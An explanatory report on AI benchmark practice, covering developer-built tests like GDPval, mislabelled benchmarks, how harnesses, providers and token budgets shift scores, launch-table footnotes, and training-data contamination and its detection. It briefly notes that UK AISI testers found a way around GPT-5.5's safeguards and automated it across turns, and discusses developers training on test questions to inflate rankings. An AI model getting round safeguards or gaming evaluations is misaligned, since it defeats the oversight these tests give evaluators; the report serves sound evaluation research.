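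### Why developers make their own tests

As models improve, public benchmarks become saturated, meaning that most leading models score close to 100% and the results no longer distinguish them. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the testing company Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench from version 4.0 of its index. All three were among the four most popular benchmarks in the announcements of 2025. To measure an improvement on its previous model, a developer may have to write harder questions itself.

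There may also be no public test for a new ability. In Baack and colleagues' data, all 12 benchmarks for strategic planning, in which a model must work out the intermediate steps towards a goal, dated from 2025. Of the 13 benchmarks for using several software tools together, 12 dated from 2024 or 2025. Developers training models in these abilities earlier had few public tests to choose from.

Companies also need private tests for their products. A company that sells a programming assistant has to know whether a new model works with its editor, its tools and the requests its customers make. The results may be very useful to that company but have little relevance to other companies' products.

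A set of questions about making a biological weapon, with model answers, could help people trying to make one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that such security concerns may discourage developers from publishing example questions. The risk justifies withholding the questions from the public, but a developer could still show them to a trusted tester.

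*VERA-MH* (2026), which describes an evaluation for AI in mental health, accepts that a developer may have good reason to release a test and a model together, for instance when the model already scores near the maximum on earlier tests or can do something new. It also warns that a model may get the top score on its developer's new test because the developer had the test during training and optimised for it. The announcement will look much the same in either case, and outsiders can begin to tell which it is only if they can run the test on other models.

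### GDPval, a developer's test that others can run

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well models do professional work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that academic tests and programming contests often fall short of the tasks people handle in their everyday jobs. GDPval is named after gross domestic product because OpenAI drew the tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy.

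*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In each task, the model receives a request, usually with reference files, and must produce something such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

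OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and kept the other 1,100 private. Its main results come from the public tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and judged which was better or whether they were equally good. Comparisons took more than an hour on average.

A competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, got the best result. It matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A developer that wanted only to promote its own model would be unlikely to publish this result, but one case does not show that developers' tests are generally impartial.

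The comparison was also of products more than models. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so that it could use a file-creation feature. They gave OpenAI's models web search, a tool for running code and several extra software libraries. The graders may sometimes have recognised which developer's model they were judging, because Grok occasionally named itself and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

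OpenAI also had opportunities to improve its own model's score that it did not extend to the others. In a separate experiment, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, more than the false lead in the selection example. OpenAI also gave an experimental version of GPT-5 additional training, which improved its performance on GDPval. OpenAI disclosed these experiments and kept them apart from the main comparison, but they show how much a test's owner can learn about raising a score on it.

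Others can run the 220 public tasks, but grading the results is difficult. OpenAI offers an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two human experts. The grader does not cover every public task, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

Artificial Analysis built its own version of OpenAI's GDPval, called GDPval-AA, with a different procedure. According to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, every model works in the company's own harness, with a command line and web access. Artificial Analysis compares two models' work on the same task, whereas OpenAI compared a model's work with a professional's. It then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a points system from chess.

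| | OpenAI's GDPval results | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 public tasks | The same 220 |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 1 |
| Harness | Different for Claude and OpenAI's models | The same for every model |
| Compared with | A human professional | Other models |
| Judges | Human experts | A panel |
| Result | Percentage of wins and ties | Elo rating |

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the tasks, attempts and judges in the newer version. An early version used a single AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, and rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 1428 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 1399. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means the judge would prefer GPT-5.2's work about 54% of the time. The ratings do not show how often either model would match a professional, so they cannot be compared with Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%.

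Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had improved its sampling and reset the rating scale for version 2. In version 2.1, one DeepSeek model has a fixed rating of 1600, and the others are measured against it. A rating of 1428 from the first version therefore cannot be compared with a 1428 from version 2.1.

OpenAI published part of GDPval, which lets others test many developers' models under the same conditions. The private part remains a bespoke evaluation that only OpenAI can run unless it grants others access. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones may have trained on the public ones, but outside testers who have only the 220 public tasks can't make that comparison.

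### Tests with the same label

Developers also choose how to describe a test, and can describe it differently from its creators. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a programming test, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the release announcements that used it did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, while xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Two developers' "reasoning" scores might therefore come from different kinds of test, such as one on programming and one on science.

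To compare these descriptions, Baack and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into categories they devised. One of them did the sorting and the others reviewed it, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed. They published the data as *benchmarking cultures 25*, so others can check it.

Even when a test is labelled accurately, it may not measure the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its tasks were chosen, how it was scored and what its creators concluded. Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used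 statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

Benchmark creators often chose questions for convenience. They relied entirely on material that was easy to obtain for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly for another 27.0%. AIME, the source of the most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, illustrates the risk. Candidates sit the exam without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

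Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics. But the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a high score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, including many of the kind that appear in launch posts. Those tests may be better or worse than those reviewed, but outsiders have less information to judge them by. When two of the reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate.

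Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests with similar stated aims ranked the models in similar order. They first excluded eight benchmarks that had technical problems or showed too little difference between models. Tests of reasoning generally agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with tests of knowledge. The two labels may therefore describe much the same thing, or a general ability may raise scores on both. The analysis did not distinguish between these explanations.

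Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another AI model, than if they shared a stated aim. In the main analysis, the effect of format was about twice as large as that of stated aim.

BBQ, a widely reported test meant to measure social bias, appears to be mislabelled. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases.

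These findings suggest that the choice of test matters more for claims about safety than for claims about capability. If one model is far more capable than another, it will probably score higher on most reasoning and knowledge tests, whichever ones its developer reports. Developers have much more room to choose favourable safety tests, because the rankings from tests with the same label were often only weakly related, and in many cases hardly related at all. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, since safety may have several distinct parts. For example, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so a developer that reports only the first result leaves out a weakness that often comes with it.

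## The same test run under different conditions

Two developers may use the same benchmark but run it differently. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that it listed Meta's LLaMA-65B at about 49% on MMLU, although Meta had published a score of about 64%. Both tests used the same model, the same questions and five worked examples in the prompt. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code that ran the test.

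### Prompts and marking

The prompts were nearly identical. EleutherAI's library, which the leaderboard used, put the word "Choices" before the options and left out the sentence that named the subject. The rules for deciding which option the model had chosen differed much more:

- The code by MMLU's creators, which Meta had adapted, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The likeliest letter counted as the answer, even if the model would rather have written some other word.
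- HELM took what the model actually wrote and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's library compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

Hugging Face ran eight models under all three. Six of them scored as follows.

| Model | MMLU creators' code | HELM | EleutherAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
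| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B came third under the first two rules and first under EleutherAI's. LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower under EleutherAI's rule, but Falcon-7B scored 10 points higher, so adding a fixed amount could not convert one kind of score into another. MMLU has too many questions for chance to explain differences this large.

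Hugging Face did not declare any of the rules correct. Choosing the rule that gives models the highest average could bring out as much as possible of what they know, but comparing only the four letters also helps weak models by ruling out every other answer for them. Volunteers eventually rewrote EleutherAI's code to match the original, and Hugging Face began running all the models again.

A year later, the team behind HELM ran all of MMLU on the major models and compared the results with the developers' own. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), the team followed HELM's practice of giving every model the same prompts, but used different ones for Anthropic's Claude.

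Programming tests usually avoid the problem of finding an answer in text, because a program can run the model's code. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the code of a real open-source project and has to fix a fault from a description. Automated tests then check the fix. They apply a consistent standard, but a more lenient one than that of the people who maintain such projects. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes written by AI. They could reject a fix for poor code quality or for breaking something else.

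The maintainers' marking was noisy too. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. METR therefore reports each result as a share of that figure, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%.

### Settings and hosts

The effect of temperature is harder to demonstrate, since scores at different temperatures in Epoch AI's trials on GPQA Diamond varied no more than scores from repeated runs. The interface through which a tester's program sends questions to the model can matter much more. Many testers use one common format because it works with almost every model, but it may not support everything a model can do. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, according to Epoch AI. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user.

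Epoch AI also ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different API providers, four times each, and every model's scores differed between providers. Some providers refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty answers or cut answers off before the agreed limit. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed equally well there at low, medium and high effort.

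Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong. If a provider lost 10% of the answers, a model that would otherwise score 80% would get 72%. For its regular benchmark results, Epoch AI normally makes sure no such errors remain. A less careful tester might publish 72% as the model's score.

Providers had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Independent testers want to publish soon after a release, when such problems are most common, so their first scores may be too low. They could use the developer's own service instead, but some hesitate to send it private test questions.

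### Tools and control logic

The harness matters more when a model works through a task in many steps. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, collected earlier examples of scores that varied with the set-up. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. GPT-4o scored 23% with one public harness, SWE-agent, and 33.2% with another, Agentless. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with Agentless, but Brand and Denain got 33% with their own set-up.

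That last gap of almost 25 points could have arisen without DeepSeek inflating its result. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the tools correctly. Developers also train their models to work with some harnesses more than others. And some harnesses produce several solutions and submit the best one, which amounts to a larger budget.

When Anthropic reported that its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench, it acknowledged that the harness affects the result. It wrote that the benchmark measures an entire "agent" and not a model in isolation.

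In one passage of its study, Epoch AI calls the harness the biggest influence on scores, and in another it says the API provider is. The test probably determines which matters more. A multiple-choice question needs hardly any harness, but a faulty provider can still lose the model's answer.

### Tokens and attempts

The number of tokens a model may use can change its score even if everything else stays the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The guide does not give the underlying scores, but reports that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. That result is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do.

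Developers also count attempts differently. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) uses two methods in one document. For the theory problems of the International Chemistry Olympiad, Google averaged the model's results over eight runs. For a benchmark in condensed matter physics it reported "pass@8", which counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If a model has the same chance p of solving each problem on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

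pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with an independent 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would average 30% with one attempt and about 94% (1 − 0.7⁸) on pass@8. If it instead always solved the same 30% of problems and never the others, it would score 30% with either one attempt or eight. Readers therefore cannot convert one score to the other without the results for each problem. Google did use pass@8 for every model on the physics benchmark, including its competitors' models.

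Where success is easy to check, OpenAI recommends that testers also consider the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. An attack that costs $40 per attempt and works 5% of the time would cost an average of $800 per success, so the low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

### What the model can remember

The largest effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave every model the same simple harness.

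OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to how the harness handled the model's memory. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest parts.

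OpenAI repeated the test on the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced a long history with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run.

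| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. The simpler harness also cost more at every level of effort.

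The harness even affects how much difference reasoning effort appears to make. Changing the effort setting moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 in the Provider Adapter harness, partly because a model that already scores 97% has almost no room to improve.

### SWE-bench Verified at three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, and their procedures differed in most of the ways described so far. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while OpenAI ran 477 for GPT-5. Google appears to have used the full set for Gemini 3.

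Anthropic also changed its procedure between its models. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it removed the planning tool and switched reasoning off. It switched reasoning back on for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged its scores over 25 runs, then returned to five runs for Opus 4.7, at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI averaged four runs for o3-mini. Google averaged ten for Gemini 3, which had a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting its answer.

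Suppose a model solves 380 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, a score of 79.7%. On the full set of 500, it would score between 76.0% (380/500), if it failed all 23 missing tasks, and 80.6% (403/500), if it solved them all.

The missing tasks probably affect scores much less than the worst case suggests. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its computers, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. But at least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% with all the tasks and would have scored 59.8% without those 16. OpenAI's 23 missing tasks may behave differently, but the worst case would require a model to fail every one of them.

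The number of runs matters little if the developer reports the average, because it affects only the precision of the score. Tools and reasoning settings matter more because they can shift every score in the same direction. If Anthropic's scores rose between Claude 4 and Opus 4.6, part of the rise may have come from switching reasoning on.

Developers nevertheless put such scores side by side. A table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists 80.6% for the new model, 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2's score came from 477 tasks, as GPT-5's did, the omitted tasks alone could change the three models' ranking.

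The testing company Vals AI ran two of them with one shared harness, mini-SWE-agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.2%. Both scores were about 2 points lower than the developers had reported, and the order of the two models was reversed. The gap between them in the Vals AI run was three tasks out of 500, well within the range of chance. The run supports the view that the models were about equally good at this test, but it doesn't show which was better. By then the benchmark had other faults, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it.

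### The launch table for GPT-6 Astra

Launch announcements often disclose differences in test procedure, but they do so in footnotes. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol and with models from Anthropic and Google on several dozen tests. It reports ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote states that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed, but does not state which harness the other models ran in.

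ARC Prize's independent results confirm Astra's 99.9%, which is its score at high effort in the Provider Adapter harness. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The gap between the two models is therefore 92 points in OpenAI's table but 55 points, about 40% smaller, when both use the Standard harness. Astra is far better at these games by either measure. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

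Other footnotes also affect how the rows should be read:

- On a new test of 20 recent software vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The footnote calls Sol's score an artefact of a 300-turn limit, and gives 11.5% for a run at similar settings that met fewer limits. Astra then has about three times Sol's score instead of seven times.
- On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for Astra and Sol. It states that this made little difference because both models are fast. The scores listed for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards.
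- On the programming test FrontierCode, Astra received extra instructions about writing clean code. It scored 64.5% on the extended version, against 63.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instructions for the test. In its earlier work on GDPval, however, instructions alone had raised GPT-5's result by 5 points.
- On BenchCAD, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its own system card.

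According to a note below the table, each score is "the maximum at any effort". Taking the best score from several effort settings favours lucky results. If six settings were equally good and chance moved each score by about 1 point, the best of the six would be 1.3 points too high on average. For comparison, Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond by 0.7 points, or between one and two questions.

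OpenAI did not arrange every row in its own favour. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it used Claude scores obtained with the official settings. It also included the Artificial Analysis index, where Astra scored 61.2, lower than all three Claude models in the table. A careful reader can tell from the footnotes which rows are safe to compare, but the table presents them all in the same way.

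### One harness for every model

Testers can make scores easier to compare by giving every model the same harness. Differences in scores are then unlikely to come from the tools or the retry rules. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that testers who adapt the harness to each model may end up tuning the harness to the test.

OpenAI's guide of May 2026 argues that the right harness depends on the claim the tester wants to support. It separates three kinds:

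- A capability claim concerns what a system can do at its best. The tester should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- A comparison claim concerns which system does better. It calls for a controlled comparison, with either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance.
- A safeguard claim concerns whether a system's protections withstand misuse. The tester should build the strongest attack that the expected kind of attacker could carry out.

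Using the same harness for every model is a poor basis for a claim about one model's capability if the harness lacks something that model needs. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. A tester who used a harness without compaction would have underestimated the model and might have judged it less dangerous than it was.

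The results of safeguard tests also depend on how the tests are run. When AISI's experts tested GPT-5.5, they found a way around its protections and built a harness that reapplied it on every turn. A test with simple prompts would have shown only that the protections withstand such prompts.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since its models had done badly in ARC Prize's Standard harness. It recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with the settings used in its own products, and suggests its open-source programming tool, Codex CLI, as one possible shared harness. A harness made by one competitor may suit that competitor's models best. But there is also evidence for the underlying point from outside OpenAI. For instance, the failed tool calls that Brand and Denain describe show that a shared harness can penalise a model for reasons unrelated to its programming ability.

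A minimal harness also favours some models over others. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model that writes good notes has an advantage over one that relies on its private reasoning. ARC Prize accepts this because it wants the model to decide what to remember, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. OpenAI treats memory as something any real product would supply. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what the test should measure.

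Maintaining a single harness also takes continuous work. Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026 and scores rose significantly, so it gave the benchmark a new version number, retested key models and stopped showing older results by default. METR also reran models when it changed the tasks and software behind its time horizon, an estimate of how long a task an AI system can complete. Without these repeat runs, readers could have mistaken the effects of the new set-up for progress in the models.

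### Publishing both results

Testers can publish both kinds of result. ARC Prize decided to do this for ARC-AGI-3, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes the Standard harness from the Provider Adapter. The standard result shows how models compare when they all use the same interface. The developer-tuned result shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. The difference between the two results shows how much the model depends on those features.

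Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a command line. The model scored 64.7% in a shared harness, where Gemini scored 68.5%, and OpenAI had reported 77.3% for it in Codex, the harness OpenAI built. The shared-harness scores are more useful to a company that wants a model for its own command-line software, and the 77.3% is more useful to one that plans to buy Codex. Neither company can conclude that Codex beats Google's best product, because the table has no score for Gemini in a harness tuned for it.

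Tuned scores are still hard to compare even when every developer supplies one. One company may have spent months on its harness and another a few days, so the comparison may be unfair even if both have the same limits on cost and time. Running each test twice is also expensive, especially for a test like ARC-AGI-3, where one run of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

Running a model in both the developer's harness and a shared one also helps testers find their own mistakes. Before the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published results on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer programming test, it ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that this reproduced OpenAI's figures. If a tester can match a developer's score in the developer's harness, a lower score in a shared harness is more likely to come from the harness than from a fault in the tester's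 equipment.

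## Contamination, faulty questions and saturation

A public benchmark becomes less informative with age, even if every tester runs it the same way. Its questions and answers spread across the internet and into training data. Reviewers also find faults in questions that earlier users assumed were sound. As models improve, their scores cluster near the maximum.

### How test questions reach a model

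Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close variants of them, in a model's training data or in material that the model can reach during the test. It can happen without any intention to cheat, by several routes:

- Exact copies. Programs that collect web pages for training may pick up a benchmark's own files. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can check it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in that data. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.
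- Paraphrases. Blog posts, teaching materials and translations repeat a question in other words, often with a worked solution.
- Near-identical tasks. The training data may contain a different exercise with the same solution. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's data included another program that does this.
- Answers found during the test. A model with web access may find the question and its answer online. In a programming task, it may find the official fix in the project's history. Filtering the training data does nothing to prevent this.

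*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists deliberate contamination, where developers train on test questions to rank higher on a leaderboard.

Near-identical tasks are the hardest case to judge, because a model that has practised flattening lists has also learned some programming. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. By this definition, they found duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The CodeForces figure is less certain. An AI model compared each problem with at least 100 training examples, and if it wrongly matched 1% of them, 63% of the problems would have at least one false match. A second model rechecked the matches, which reduces this risk. The first model also missed many true duplicates,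 so the figure could also be too low.

### What leaked questions do to a score

Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly. If it answers a share p of the rest correctly, then

observed score = c + (1 − c)p

If 20% of a benchmark's questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly, an overall score of 80% means it answered only 75% of the other questions correctly, since (0.80 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.75.

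Unequal leakage can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, model A scored 80% and model B scored 76%. If model A had seen a fifth of the questions in training and answered all of those correctly, and model B had seen none, model B would be 1 point better on questions new to both. The order reverses once the share leaked to model A exceeds one sixth, which is 33 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. If the same questions had leaked to both models and both answered them correctly, the order would stay the same but the gap would shrink. With 20% leaked, a true gap of 5 points would appear as 4.

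Leakage also helps weak models more than strong ones, because a strong model would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway. If 20% of the questions have leaked, a model that would otherwise score 40% gets 52%, and one that would score 95% gets 96%.

The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as difficult as the others, that the model remembers all of them, and that seeing them does not help with the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the last assumption with MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They trained Olmo 3 on half of the 250 questions, with worked answers written by a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the questions the model had seen and to 87% on those it had not. Comparing the two halves to check for contamination would have shown a gap of less than 1 point, even though the overall score had risen by more than 20.

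Whether such a gain is false depends on how far it carries over to other tests. The MuSR training did not improve Olmo 3's score on a different set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because the model was scoring close to chance on them. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised its score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55% to 67%, so there the model seems to have learned something more general.

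The researchers also added duplicates to ordinary training data at a rate they considered realistic, four per 10,000 examples for each leaked question. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than the same models trained without the duplicates. However, they took the rate from MBPP, whose basic exercises are common online. The data they searched contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows what contamination at that rate could do but doesn't measure how much published MuSR scores are inflated.

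### Ways to detect contamination

Developers usually search their training data for passages that share a run of text with test questions, then remove those passages. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. These filters can catch exact copies but miss most rewording. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data may still lead a model to the answer after a developer has removed the original question. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models because it is private.

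Some benchmark creators put a "canary", a unique and meaningless string of characters, in their files. Developers can discard any document that contains it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce it was probably trained on such a document. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the canary or a developer does not filter for it.

A model may also have memorised the order of the questions in a benchmark's file. To test for this, an evaluator measures the probability that the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then in 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. The evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, which many paid interfaces do not provide. The test also misses questions that the model saw individually or reworded.

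### GSM1k, a twin test

Researchers can also detect contamination by writing new questions that match an old test in style and difficulty. If a model does much worse on the new questions, it has probably benefited from exposure to the old ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built to match the primary-school word problems in GSM8k (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

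The company Scale AI had people write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. The team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

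Two checks with people suggested that GSM8k and GSM1k were well matched. When shown four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests with the same harness and prompt. The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. With tests of this size and scores near 80%, a gap of more than about 3 points would rarely arise by chance. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems; Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

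Leading developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or their models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula above also predicts smaller gains for strong models.

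Leaked questions did not fully explain the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model whose score dropped a lot assigned the text a fairly low probability, and another group of models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but their scores hardly dropped. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, for instance by collecting similar problems for training or choosing the version of the model that scores best.

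Twin tests also have a limitation, as the MuSR experiment shows. If training on one kind of problem improves a model's performance on all problems of that kind, its scores on the old test and the twin will rise together. Equal scores on GSM8k and GSM1k are good evidence that a model did not depend on memorised answers, but they do not show that it would do equally well on school mathematics set in an unfamiliar style.

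### The SWE-bench Verified audit

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had both leaked and faulty questions. Its tasks come from public records of bugs and fixes in 12 open-source Python projects, and models cannot see the tests that check their fixes. OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair tasks in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, of which it kept 500.

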